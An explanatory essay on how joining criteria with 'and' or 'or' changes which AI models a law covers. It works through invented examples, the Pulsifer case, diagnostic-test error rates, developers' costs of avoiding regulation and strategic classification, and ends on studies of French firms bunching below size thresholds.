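# "And" or "or": how joined criteria decide which AI systems a rule covers

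## How a rule says what it covers

The coverage definition in a law on artificial intelligence sets out which systems, products or firms the law applies to. It may be a single sentence or a string of terms that refer to one another. A developer who falls outside it has no duties under the law, however strict the law is. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, separates four matters that have to be fixed: what the law regulates, who must comply, where it applies and from when. With AI, most of the difficulty is in defining what the law regulates, because the term "AI" covers programs that play games, write text, predict the structure of proteins or diagnose eye disease, and these carry very different risks.

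A firm that cannot tell whether a law applies to it may spend money on duties it does not have, or neglect duties it does have and face a penalty later. For this reason, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a law aimed at "frontier models" (roughly, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time) must define the phrase. What such a law should regulate is also open to dispute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, such as the interface for its inputs and outputs. By these definitions, a chatbot is a system that contains a model, and a law may put different duties on the makers of each. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft such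 laws, observes that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach. The choice between "and" and "or" can have this effect.

### Criteria and proxies

A coverage definition consists of criteria, each of which is a test that a system or firm either meets or does not, such as having more than ten million users. Many criteria are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a fixed value and apply closer scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American law has long used thresholds outside AI. The Federal Reserve applies heightened supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue can be exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

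For AI, the same authors distinguish properties of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of building the model, properties of the model (such as its score on a test) and the model's impact (such as its number of users). Developers learn these at different times. They can estimate how much computation training will need before it starts, but they can test the model only after training and count its users only after release. A duty that applies during training can therefore hardly depend on the number of users.

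Each of these quantities is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk a rule is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that training compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Layered proxies like this are especially prone to drift from their original purpose.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and Our World in Data equates one FLOP with one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate the total from the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Passing one token through the model takes roughly two operations per parameter, a rule of thumb that Epoch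 AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives along with its exceptions. Working back through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. The result is an approximation that *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calls the backbone of modern work on scaling:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens it takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and a threshold of 10²⁵ would lie between the two totals.

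The figure omits the computation a model uses when people run it, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the legal regimes it compares imposes any duty based on that computation. It is also unsettled which models' operations count toward the total. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. A total that leaves out the larger model misses most of the compute behind the small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also notes that current laws rely on figures that developers report themselves.

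### Ways of joining criteria

Suppose a legislature wants developers of risky models to commission a yearly safety audit and is considering three criteria: the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train; more than ten million people use it each month; it scores above 50% on a set test of finding flaws in software. Four models are on the market. Heron meets all three criteria. Lark meets the compute and flaw-finding criteria but has few users. Finch meets only the compute criterion, because it is a weak model with few users. Wren, a small, popular translation program, meets only the user criterion.

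| Form | The invented rule in that form | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive definition | A model that meets all three criteria | Heron |
| Disjunctive definition | A model that meets any of the three | Heron, Lark, Finch, Wren |
| k-of-n rule | A model that meets at least two of the three | Heron, Lark |
| Main rule with an exclusion | A model that meets any of the three, except one that only translates | Heron, Lark, Finch |
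| Rebuttable presumption | A model above 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer proves that it scores 50% or less | Heron, Lark, and Finch until its developer proves the low score |

The rows use the same signs of danger and differ only in how the legislature combines them. Real drafters also have to choose how to combine criteria. The US defence authorisation act of 2018 gives five alternative descriptions of AI. An earlier draft of California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, used a compute test *or* a performance test, while a later draft used a compute test *and* a cost test.

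The k-of-n rule is the general case. With three criteria, a k of three gives the conjunctive definition and a k of one gives the disjunctive. The version in the table mixes the two, since it could equally read "compute and users, or compute and flaw-finding, or users and flaw-finding".

An exclusion removes from coverage something that the main definition would include. Logically, it is another criterion joined by "and". If a rule excludes models that only translate, for example, a model is covered only if it meets the main definition and does more than translate. Adding exclusions to a disjunctive definition therefore makes it partly conjunctive, even if the word "and" doesn't appear in the text.

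The presumption is harder to classify because it concerns proof as well as logic. If every model's score were known, the presumption would cover the same models as a conjunctive rule on compute and flaw-finding. But scores are often unknown or disputed. The conjunctive rule ordinarily wouldn't cover Finch until a regulator showed that it scores above 50%, whereas the presumption covers Finch until its developer shows that it doesn't.

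Legislatures can add two devices to any of these forms. A backstop clause provides another way to cover what the main criteria miss. Designation lets a regulator make the final decision on whether a named model or firm falls under the rule.

### Covering too much and too little

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk in question, and under-inclusive when it misses things that do. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) that any rule is liable to both errors, because it generalises to serve some justification. The justification for a minimum driving age of sixteen is that only responsible people should drive, but some fifteen-year-olds would drive responsibly and some adults do not.

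An official could treat the age limit as a rule of thumb and decide each case by the limit's justification. That would correct the errors, at least if the official judged well, but the number sixteen would no longer decide any case. On Schauer's account, a rule exists only where officials treat the generalisation as entrenched, meaning that they follow it even when its justification does not support the result. The choice between "and" and "or" therefore matters much more than it would if an inspector could simply judge whether each model was dangerous. Once the wording is entrenched, Lark is exempt from the audit under the conjunctive rule, however alarming its ability to find flaws.

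A restaurant with the rule "No dogs allowed" can narrow it to correct over-inclusion, by admitting a well-behaved guide dog, or broaden it to correct under-inclusion, by turning away bears and pigs. Schauer suggests that narrowing involves a smaller assertion of authority, but cautions that this depends on how one weighs the two kinds of official mistake. If this also holds for AI rules, a regulator can more easily leave a harmless model alone than pursue a dangerous one that the text does not cover. The mistakes of a definition that joins its criteria with "and" will then be harder to correct after enactment, because such a definition is more likely to cover too little.

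Schuett argues that the law requires definitions to avoid both errors. He derives the ban on over-inclusion from the principle of proportionality, which in EU law forbids measures that go beyond what their objectives require, and the ban on under-inclusion from the need for a law to be effective. He argues that definitions of "AI" meet neither requirement. For example, a definition that covers anything that can achieve goals in the world includes game-playing programs that need no regulation. It may also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goals.

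His remedy is to define coverage by technical approach, application and capability, preferably in combination. His example is a regulation covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). He says a conjunctive definition like this is more precise and less over-inclusive. But it would not cover a police force's facial recognition system trained by another method, even though the people whose faces it scans would run much the same risks.

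### What negation does

The criteria so far describe what a rule covers. Many laws also list what they exempt, and in those lists "and" and "or" have the opposite effect.

Suppose the invented rule covered every model but exempted any that took no more than 10²⁵ operations to train, *and* had no more than ten million monthly users, *and* scored no more than 50% on the test. A model that exceeded any one of these limits would be covered, so Heron, Lark, Finch and Wren would all owe an audit. This is the disjunctive rule, even though the exemption uses "and". If the exemption used "or" instead, meeting any one limit would exempt a model, and only Heron would owe an audit.

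Logicians know these equivalences as De Morgan's laws:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

not (A or B or C) = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

An exemption therefore leaves more systems covered if it requires every condition to be met than if it requires any one of them. To tell whether a definition is broad, a reader has to check both the conjunction and whether the list includes systems or exempts them.

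### When "and" is itself in dispute

Unlike the formulas, English has no brackets, and the dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) arose from that difference. The case concerned a provision that lets federal judges disregard the mandatory minimum sentence for some drug offenders. To qualify, an offender must satisfy five requirements, one of which is that "the defendant does not have" (A) more than four criminal history points, excluding points from one-point offences, (B) a prior three-point offence, "and" (C) a prior two-point violent offence. Longer past sentences generally carry more points, with three for a sentence of more than thirteen months.

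Mark Pulsifer faced a minimum of fifteen years for distributing methamphetamine. His two earlier three-point offences gave him six points, so A and B applied to him but C did not. He argued that the provision meant "not (A and B and C)", which ruled out only defendants who met all three criteria. The government argued that "does not have" applied to each item in turn, giving "not A, and not B, and not C", so any one of the three was enough to disqualify him.

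Six justices sided with the government. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that grammar permits both readings. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, but a hospital that tells a patient not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before a procedure forbids all three individually. She chose between the readings by looking at the content of the list. On Pulsifer's reading, item A would be redundant, because anyone with a three-point and a two-point offence already has five points, which is more than four. His reading would also sort offenders perversely, since a person with one three-point offence and one violent two-point offence would lose the chance of relief, while a person with five violent three-point offences and no two-point offence would keep it.

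Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought Pulsifer's reading was the ordinary one. Congress had used "or" in three neighbouring paragraphs where it wanted a single trait to disqualify a defendant. The government had conceded in a lower court that its opponents' reading was the most natural, and in a study submitted to the Court, the largest share of ordinary Americans read a sentence of this structure the same way. Gorsuch also denied that item A was redundant. Some old offences are worth three points because of the sentence imposed but no longer count towards the total, so a defendant can have B and C without A. The majority replied that an offence that adds no points is not a three-point offence.

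The reading of "and" affected whether many drug offenders could get relief. According to a Sentencing Commission analysis of 2021 data cited in the dissent, about 66% of drug offenders would be eligible on Pulsifer's reading and about 44% on the government's. About 33% had been eligible before Congress relaxed the provision in 2018.

The justices even disagreed about whether "or" would have prevented the dispute. Gorsuch was sure it would have, while the majority expected the same dispute in reverse. An AI law that exempts models which "do not have" a list of features is open to the same argument. Its drafters can prevent this by saying either that a model is exempt if it has *none* of the features or that it is exempt if it lacks *at least one*.

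## How each added criterion changes the number of systems covered

Adding a criterion with "and" shrinks the group of systems that a definition covers, and adding it with "or" expands the group, though either can leave it unchanged. Advice to use more than one criterion is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to join them. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, warn against relying on training compute alone, but a second criterion could halve the number of covered models or double it, depending on the conjunction and on how many models meet both criteria.

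### Independent criteria

Two criteria are independent if the models that meet one are neither more nor less likely than the rest to meet the other. The shares of models that meet each criterion, written p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then determine the size of the covered group:

share covered under "all" = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

share covered under "any" = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The formula for "any" follows from De Morgan's laws, since the product of the complements is the share of models that fail every criterion.

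Take a market of 1,000 models and a set of independent criteria, each of which 200 models meet.

| Number of criteria | Models covered under "all" | Models covered under "any" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 360 |
| 3 | 8 | 488 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 590 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 672 |

Under "all", each further criterion cuts the number of models covered to a fifth. Under "any", each further criterion adds fewer models (160, then 128, then 102), because the definition already covers a growing share of the models that meet the new criterion. A k-of-n rule falls in between. For example, a rule that requires two of three criteria covers 104 models. Even lenient criteria can make an "all" rule narrow. If 80% of models meet each of ten independent criteria, a definition that requires all ten covers only about 11% of models.

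### Overlap, nesting and redundancy

Criteria in AI rules are rarely independent. For any two criteria, however they are related,

models covered by "A or B" = models meeting A + models meeting B − models meeting both

so each extra model in the overlap adds one to the count for "and" and takes one from the count for "or". If 200 models meet A and 200 meet B, the overlap can be anything from 0 to 200. At 200, the criteria pick out the same models and the choice of conjunction makes no difference. At 0, the criteria are mutually exclusive, so "A and B" covers nothing and "A or B" covers 400.

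President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used two criteria that few models would both meet. Its interim reporting rule, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations. Biological models generally take far less compute to train than the largest language models, so the biological clause added an almost separate group of models. If the rule had used "and" instead of "or", it would have covered hardly any models.

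Two criteria are nested when every model that meets the stricter one also meets the looser one. The simplest example is a pair of compute thresholds. If 200 models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train and 50 of those took more than 10²⁶, a rule that requires both thresholds covers 50 models and a rule that requires either covers 200. A drafter could delete the lower threshold from the "and" rule, or the higher threshold from the "or" rule, without changing which models are covered.

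A criterion is redundant when a law is passed if the law would cover the same existing models without it. The $100 million cost floor in the final draft of SB 1047 was redundant in this way. Training with more than 10²⁶ operations already cost more than $100 million, so the floor excluded no models at first, though it could have excluded some as computing became cheaper.

Models that score high on one capability test usually score high on others, but not always. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models'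 scores on ten benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, since both rely on data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Zhu's configurations can also include the same model at several reasoning settings.

If scores on two tests followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of about 0.8, and a fifth of models passed each test, about 130 models in 1,000 would pass both and about 270 would pass at least one. If the tests were independent, 40 would pass both and 360 would pass at least one. Adding capability tests to a list therefore changes coverage less than the product formulas give, whether the tests are joined by "and" or "or".

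A criterion can change the number of systems covered much more if it has little relation to the others. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues noted that leading developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be small firms by head count. A definition that required both a large training run and a large workforce might have left them out.

### Criteria as imperfect tests

The number of models a rule covers does not show whether they are the right ones. One way to measure that is to treat each criterion as an imperfect test for danger. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of dangerous models it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless models it flags (medical writers usually report 1 − f, called specificity). Missing a dangerous model is under-inclusion, and flagging a harmless one is over-inclusion.

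Doctors who give a patient two tests have to combine the results in the same way. They call the "and" rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to clear the patient, and the "or" rule "believe the positive". Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the error rates of both. They assume that errors are independent within each group: among infected patients, a miss by one test makes a miss by the other no more likely, and the same goes for false alarms among healthy patients. For two tests, the results are:

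| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | s_A × s_B | f_A × f_B |
| A or B | 1 − (1 − s_A)(1 − s_B) | 1 − (1 − f_A)(1 − f_B) |

The same size formulas apply separately to the dangerous group and the harmless group. Adding a criterion with "and" lowers the share of each group that the rule covers, and adding one with "or" raises it, so neither can cover both more dangerous systems and fewer harmless ones than a single test does.

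Requiring a majority of tests can give both higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than using one test. Suppose three tests each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. Requiring all three gives a sensitivity of 72.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Requiring any one gives 99.9% and 27.1%, and requiring two of the three gives 97.2% and 2.8%. The gain depends on the errors being independent, since three tests that always err together are no more accurate than one.

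Rules that mix "and" with "or" can also do well. For three rapid COVID-19 tests, Böttcher and colleagues compared all 256 ways of turning three results into one verdict. Apart from calling everyone positive or everyone negative, four rules offered the best trade-offs between sensitivity and false alarms. One of them counted a patient as infected if the Siemens test was positive, or if the other two both were. This rule, which works like a main criterion with a backstop clause, had a sensitivity of 84.6%, compared with 68.7% for the Siemens test alone, and a false-alarm rate of only 0.003%. None of the four rules used "and" alone, because the tests raised so few false alarms that requiring them to agree could prevent very few more.

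### An example with 200 models

Suppose 200 models are on the market and 10 of them are dangerous. Test A flags 9 of the 10 and 30 of the other 190. Test B flags 8 of the 10 and 20 of the 190. If errors are independent within each group, a rule that covers only models flagged by both tests covers, on average, 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 dangerous models and 190 × (30/190) × (20/190) ≈ 3.2 harmless ones. A rule that covers models flagged by at least one test covers, on average, 9 + 8 − 7.2 = 9.8 dangerous models and 30 + 20 − 3.2 = 46.8 harmless ones.

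A regulator using "A and B" would oversee about 10 models, most of them dangerous, and miss nearly 3 dangerous ones. A regulator using "A or B" would miss almost none but would oversee about 57 models, 47 of them harmless. Both results assume that no developer alters a model to fail a test.

The tests are independent only within each group. Across the whole market they are related, because both tend to flag dangerous models. Test A flags 39 of the 200 models and test B flags 28, so applying the product formula to the whole market gives an overlap of about 5.5 models, but the actual overlap is 10.4.

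The rules also require different amounts of testing. If the regulator runs A on every model, "and" requires running B only on the 39 that A flagged, while "or" requires running it only on the 161 that A cleared. Böttcher and colleagues show that testing in sequence leaves the error rates unchanged. Running fewer tests is useful if one criterion is easy to check, as training compute is, and the other needs a long evaluation.

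### Correlated errors

Two tests of the same ability are likely to err on the same models. Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, faced this problem when combining tests for an infection in sheep. They add a covariance term, c, to the sensitivity of "and", which becomes s_A × s_B + c, and subtract c from the sensitivity of "or". They adjust the false-alarm rates in the same way, using a separate term.

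The covariance has a maximum because test B flags only 8 of the dangerous models, so at most 8 of them can be flagged by both tests. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint between zero (independence) and this maximum to represent moderate dependence, and the middle column below does the same for the 200 models.

| Rule | Independent errors | Moderately correlated errors | Greatest possible overlap |
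|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.2 dangerous, 3.2 harmless | 7.6 dangerous, 11.6 harmless | 8 dangerous, 20 harmless |
| A or B | 9.8 dangerous, 46.8 harmless | 9.4 dangerous, 38.4 harmless | 9 dangerous, 30 harmless |

When the two criteria are correlated, the "and" rule and the "or" rule cover more of the same systems. The "and" rule catches less than one additional dangerous model on average, but its false alarms more than triple. At the greatest possible overlap, every system that meets B also meets A, so "A and B" covers the same systems as B alone, and "A or B" covers the same systems as A alone.

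*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case with similar numbers. Among 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice, the first test flagged 9 of the 10 who had cancer. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have raised sensitivity from 90% to 99%. Sensitivity stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same patient. It also added 48 false alarms. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but larger comparisons also show dependence. In data on nine antibody tests, Böttcher and colleagues found that two tests both detected an infected sample about 42% more often, on average, than they would have if their results were independent.

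### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one, and people will disagree about that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that some stakeholders may be more willing to accept unnecessary audits, while others may be more willing to accept that some dangerous systems escape scrutiny.

Let one miss cost as much as r false alarms. In the example with independent errors, "A and B" misses 2.8 dangerous models and covers 3.2 harmless ones, for a total cost of 2.8r + 3.2. "A or B" costs 0.2r + 46.8. The two are equal when

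r = (46.8 − 3.2) / (2.8 − 0.2) ≈ 16.8

"Or" is the better rule if a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, and otherwise "and" is. The two rules differ only on models that exactly one test flags, which "or" covers and "and" does not. The break-even ratio is therefore the number of harmless models in that group divided by the number of dangerous ones.

Near that ratio, though, it is best to use test A alone. It misses 1 dangerous model and covers 30 harmless ones, which is better than either joined rule when r is between 14.9 and 21.1. A regulator may find it easier to think in probabilities. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who treats every patient with at least a 5% chance of disease is in effect counting an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In the example, a model that only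 A flags has a 6.3% chance of being dangerous, and one that only B flags has a 4.5% chance. A regulator with a 5% cut-off would cover the first model and leave out the second, which is the same as using A alone.

Once r passes about 716, covering all 200 models has a lower expected loss than even "A or B", which still misses 0.2 dangerous models on average. Someone who thinks a single miss could be catastrophic may therefore have reason to reject both tests.

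The case for "and" is stronger when dangerous models are rarer. With the same error rates, the break-even ratio would rise from 16.8 to about 176 if only 1 of the 200 models were dangerous, and fall to about 8 if 20 were. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, find the same pattern in prostate cancer diagnosis, after allowing for the cost and harm of testing. They set the benefit of treating a sick man at about 2.85 times the harm of treating a healthy one. It was then best to require two positive blood tests for men with a 12% to 27% chance of cancer, to use one test alone from 27% to 44%, and to accept a positive result on either of two tests from 44% to 63%. Below 12% they would neither test nor treat, and above 63% they would treat without testing.

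These thresholds, like the ratio of 16.8, assume independent errors. With the moderate correlation in the table, the break-even ratio for the 200 models is 14.9, and with the greatest overlap it is 10. But errors may be correlated differently among dangerous models than among harmless ones. If they overlap as much as possible among dangerous models and never among harmless ones, the ratio is 50. If they overlap as little as possible among dangerous models and as much as possible among harmless ones, it is 3.3. A regulator who knows only each test's individual accuracy therefore cannot tell whether "and" or "or" is better for any r between 3.3 and 50. The regulator also needs to know how often the tests agree on the same models. Fanshawe and colleagues advise researchers to publish this information by cross-tabulating the results of all the tests against the true condition.

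## How avoidance works when criteria are joined

The counts so far treat every model as fixed. But a developer who knows the criteria can change the model, the firm or the paperwork so that a rule no longer applies, and has reason to do so whenever that costs less than complying. The avoidance cost is the least a developer must spend or give up to fall outside a definition. It depends on the cost of failing each criterion and on how the definition joins them.

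### Avoidance cost under each form

Heron, the invented model from earlier, meets all three criteria of the audit rule. Suppose its developer could bring training compute below 10²⁵ operations by retraining a slightly smaller model for $5 million. Keeping monthly users below ten million would cost $20 million in lost sales. Lowering the flaw-finding score to 50% would cost $60 million, because many customers pay for that skill.

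To leave a conjunctive definition, the developer needs to fail just one criterion and will pick the cheapest. To leave a disjunctive one, the developer has to fail them all. If c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ are the costs of failing each criterion, then

avoidance cost under "all" = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

avoidance cost under "any" = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A k-of-n rule stops applying once a model meets only k − 1 of the criteria. If the model meets all n, its developer can avoid the rule by making it fail the n − k + 1 criteria that are easiest to fail.

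| Rule | What Heron's developer must fail | Avoidance cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | Compute | $5 million |
| At least two of the three | Compute and users | $25 million |
| Any of the three | Compute, users and flaw-finding | $85 million |

Avoiding a rule saves the developer money only if complying would cost more. If the audit and the repairs it leads to would cost $10 million, the developer will avoid the "and" rule and comply with the other two. At $30 million it will also avoid the two-of-three rule, and at $100 million it will avoid even the "or" rule, which costs the most to avoid.

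The $85 million sum is correct only if each change affects only one criterion. If making Heron worse at finding flaws also shortens its training, the $60 million change brings compute below the threshold as well, and the total is $80 million. At the extreme, the most expensive change also makes the model fail every other criterion, and the developer pays for that change alone. Changes can also work against each other. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and a lower price may attract users whom the developer then has to turn away, which would push the total above $85 million. A criterion that the model never met adds nothing to the total, so at the same prices the developer of Lark, which has few users, would pay $65 million to escape the disjunctive rule.

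Many definitions use both "and" and "or". Such a rule can cover a model in several ways, and a developer who wants to avoid it must fail at least one criterion in each. Suppose the rule covers models that meet the flaw-finding criterion, or both the compute and the user criteria. Heron's developer must spend $60 million to fail the flaw-finding criterion and $5 million to fail one of the other two. If the rule instead requires flaw-finding and either of the other two, the developer can fail both the compute and the user criteria for $25 million and keep the model's flaw-finding ability.

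When a criterion appears in several routes, the developer pays only once to fail it. The two-of-three rule has three routes, one for each pair of criteria. Failing the compute criterion blocks two of them, and failing the user criterion blocks the third. Avoiding the rule therefore costs $25 million. Adding up the cheapest criterion in each route would give $30 million, because it counts one criterion twice.

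An exclusion gives the developer another way to avoid the rule. If the disjunctive rule exempted research models, and Heron's developer could spend $3 million to qualify, the avoidance cost would fall from $85 million to $3 million. Adding more "or" criteria to the main definition would not raise it again.

### When failing a criterion removes the danger

The conjunctive rule is easy to avoid because of its compute criterion. A version of Heron trained with just under 10²⁵ operations would find flaws about as well as before, so the developer would give up little and the danger would remain. Heron's ability to find flaws makes it dangerous, but customers also pay for that ability, so a developer who really removed it would lose $60 million and eliminate the reason for the audit.

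A conjunctive definition can therefore resist avoidance if all its criteria are of this kind. Suppose the legislature required audits only for models that can find flaws in software *and* can exploit them without human help, and suppose the cheapest way for Heron's developer to avoid the rule was to remove the second ability, at a cost of $50 million. Avoidance would then cost ten times what it did before, even though the rule still uses "and". Adding the compute criterion with another "and" would bring the cost back to $5 million, because a developer can avoid a conjunctive rule by failing only the cheapest criterion.

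This depends on the test measuring the ability itself. If the developer can lower Heron's score without lowering its skill, failing the criterion only requires fooling the test.

Avoidance also changes how "A and B" compares with "A or B" for the 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, whose tests had independent errors. Suppose the developers of half the dangerous models can easily make them fail test A without making them safer, but no developer can easily make a model fail test B. On average, "A and B" now covers 3.6 dangerous models instead of 7.2, and "A or B" covers 8.9 instead of 9.8. If the harmless models' results don't change, "A or B" becomes the better rule once a miss is about 8 times as bad as a false alarm, down from about 17 times.

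Test B alone covers 8 dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, whether or not anyone tampers with test A. It beats both joined rules if missing a dangerous model is between about 4 and 30 times as bad as covering a harmless one. If one criterion is hard to fail on purpose and the other is easy, a legislature may do better to use only the first than to join them with "and" or "or".

### Strategic classification

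Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant can then change their own features, at a cost, before Jury applies it. For example, if a school admits pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, which does predict success at school, parents might fill an attic with unread books. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2 units to Contestant, who therefore makes a change only if it costs less than that. Jury's score is the share of people whose classification is correct for their *original* features.

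For a coverage definition, "accepted" means "not covered". The developer is Contestant, and the legislature is Jury.

The solution depends on how much it costs to change features. Hardt and colleagues first consider "separable" costs. In the simplest case, every set of features has its own cost. Moving to a higher-cost set costs the difference, and moving to a lower-cost one is free. Jury then does best by accepting everyone whose features have a cost above some cut-off. Anyone less than 2 units below the cut-off will change their features to reach it, so Jury should place it 2 units above the point where it wants to divide people. Similarly, a legislature that wants to cover models above 10²⁵ operations, and expects developers to trim their training runs, would set the legal threshold somewhat lower.

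In a second result, suppose Contestant has several ways of gaming the rule, each with its own scale of difficulty, and always uses the easiest. Jury then needs a cut-off on each scale and should accept only people who pass them all. If a coverage definition likewise exempts only models that pass every test, then by De Morgan's laws it covers any model that fails at least one. Its criteria are therefore joined by "or", and each one blocks an easy way to avoid coverage.

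The result does not support every list joined by "or", because each of Jury's tests is a cut-off on the cost of a particular kind of gaming, and a legislature's criteria may not be cut-offs of this kind. Finding the cut-offs also becomes much slower as the number of price lists grows. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises the assumption of separable costs as unrealistic, because it implies that moving between any two sets of features must be free in at least one direction.

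Ignoring gaming can make a classifier much less accurate. In a spam-detection experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate on unaltered data. Its accuracy fell to about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, once the people it judged could alter their data in response.

### Passing the tests one at a time

The formula for "any" assumes that a model must pass every exemption test at the same time. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) compares this with taking the tests in sequence, where a candidate who has passed one test can change again before the next, even if they would then fail the first.

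In their example, a candidate has two features, x₁ and x₂, which both start at 0, and the effort of changing them is measured by the straight-line distance moved. The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires x₁ ≥ 1. The shortest move that passes both tests at once is to (1, 1), a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the tests come in sequence, the candidate can move to (0, ¼), pass the first test, then move to (1, ¼) and pass the second. The total distance is only 1.25, although the candidate would now fail the first test.

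Cohen and colleagues prove that passing the tests in sequence never requires more total change than passing them together, and that it can require less by any factor. In the proof, the two tests call for nearly opposite changes to one feature, so passing both at once requires a very large change to the other feature. A candidate who takes them in turn can change the first feature back and forth, and those changes total 3 however large the other change would have been.

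The advantage disappears if the tests never conflict. This is guaranteed when raising any feature can never turn a pass into a fail, provided that the effort of changing features is measured as an ordinary distance. AI criteria may often satisfy a version of this condition. For example, using less compute will rarely push a model's test score above a limit. But the criteria on users and compute may conflict if a smaller model is cheaper and so more popular.

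The order of testing does not change the error rates for fixed models, but it matters when developers can alter a model between tests. If a regulator checks flaw-finding only before release, a developer can suppress the ability for the test and restore it afterwards. A definition can prevent this by covering any model that meets a criterion at any time, even if an earlier test found that it did not.

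Cohen and colleagues also propose defending against gaming by making every test stricter by the most that a candidate could shift its result. No unqualified candidate can then pass, and among rules with that property this one accepts the largest number of qualified candidates. Applied to AI coverage, such a rule would cover every dangerous model and as few harmless ones as possible. But it would still cover some harmless models near the line whose developers can't change them enough to escape it. The proof also assumes that the original tests classify every unaltered candidate correctly, which no AI criterion does.

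### French firms and Japanese cars

These models assume that people respond to legal cut-offs. Economists check this by looking for "bunching", an unusually large number of firms or products just on the favourable side of a cut-off. The best-studied cases involve a single cut-off, so they don't show how people respond to a list of criteria.

In France, many labour duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, establish a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan and report its labour contracts to the administration every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied tax records covering French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly with size, following a power law. In France, the number is unusually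 high just below 50 employees, unusually low from there to about 59, and beyond that remains below what the curve for smaller firms predicts. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

Garicano and colleagues inferred from the shape of the break that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These figures depend heavily on the model. The estimated tax ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% under other assumptions about how quickly returns diminish as firms grow. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2012) fits the same break with a one-off cost of about a year's average salary and a payroll tax of only 0.04%.

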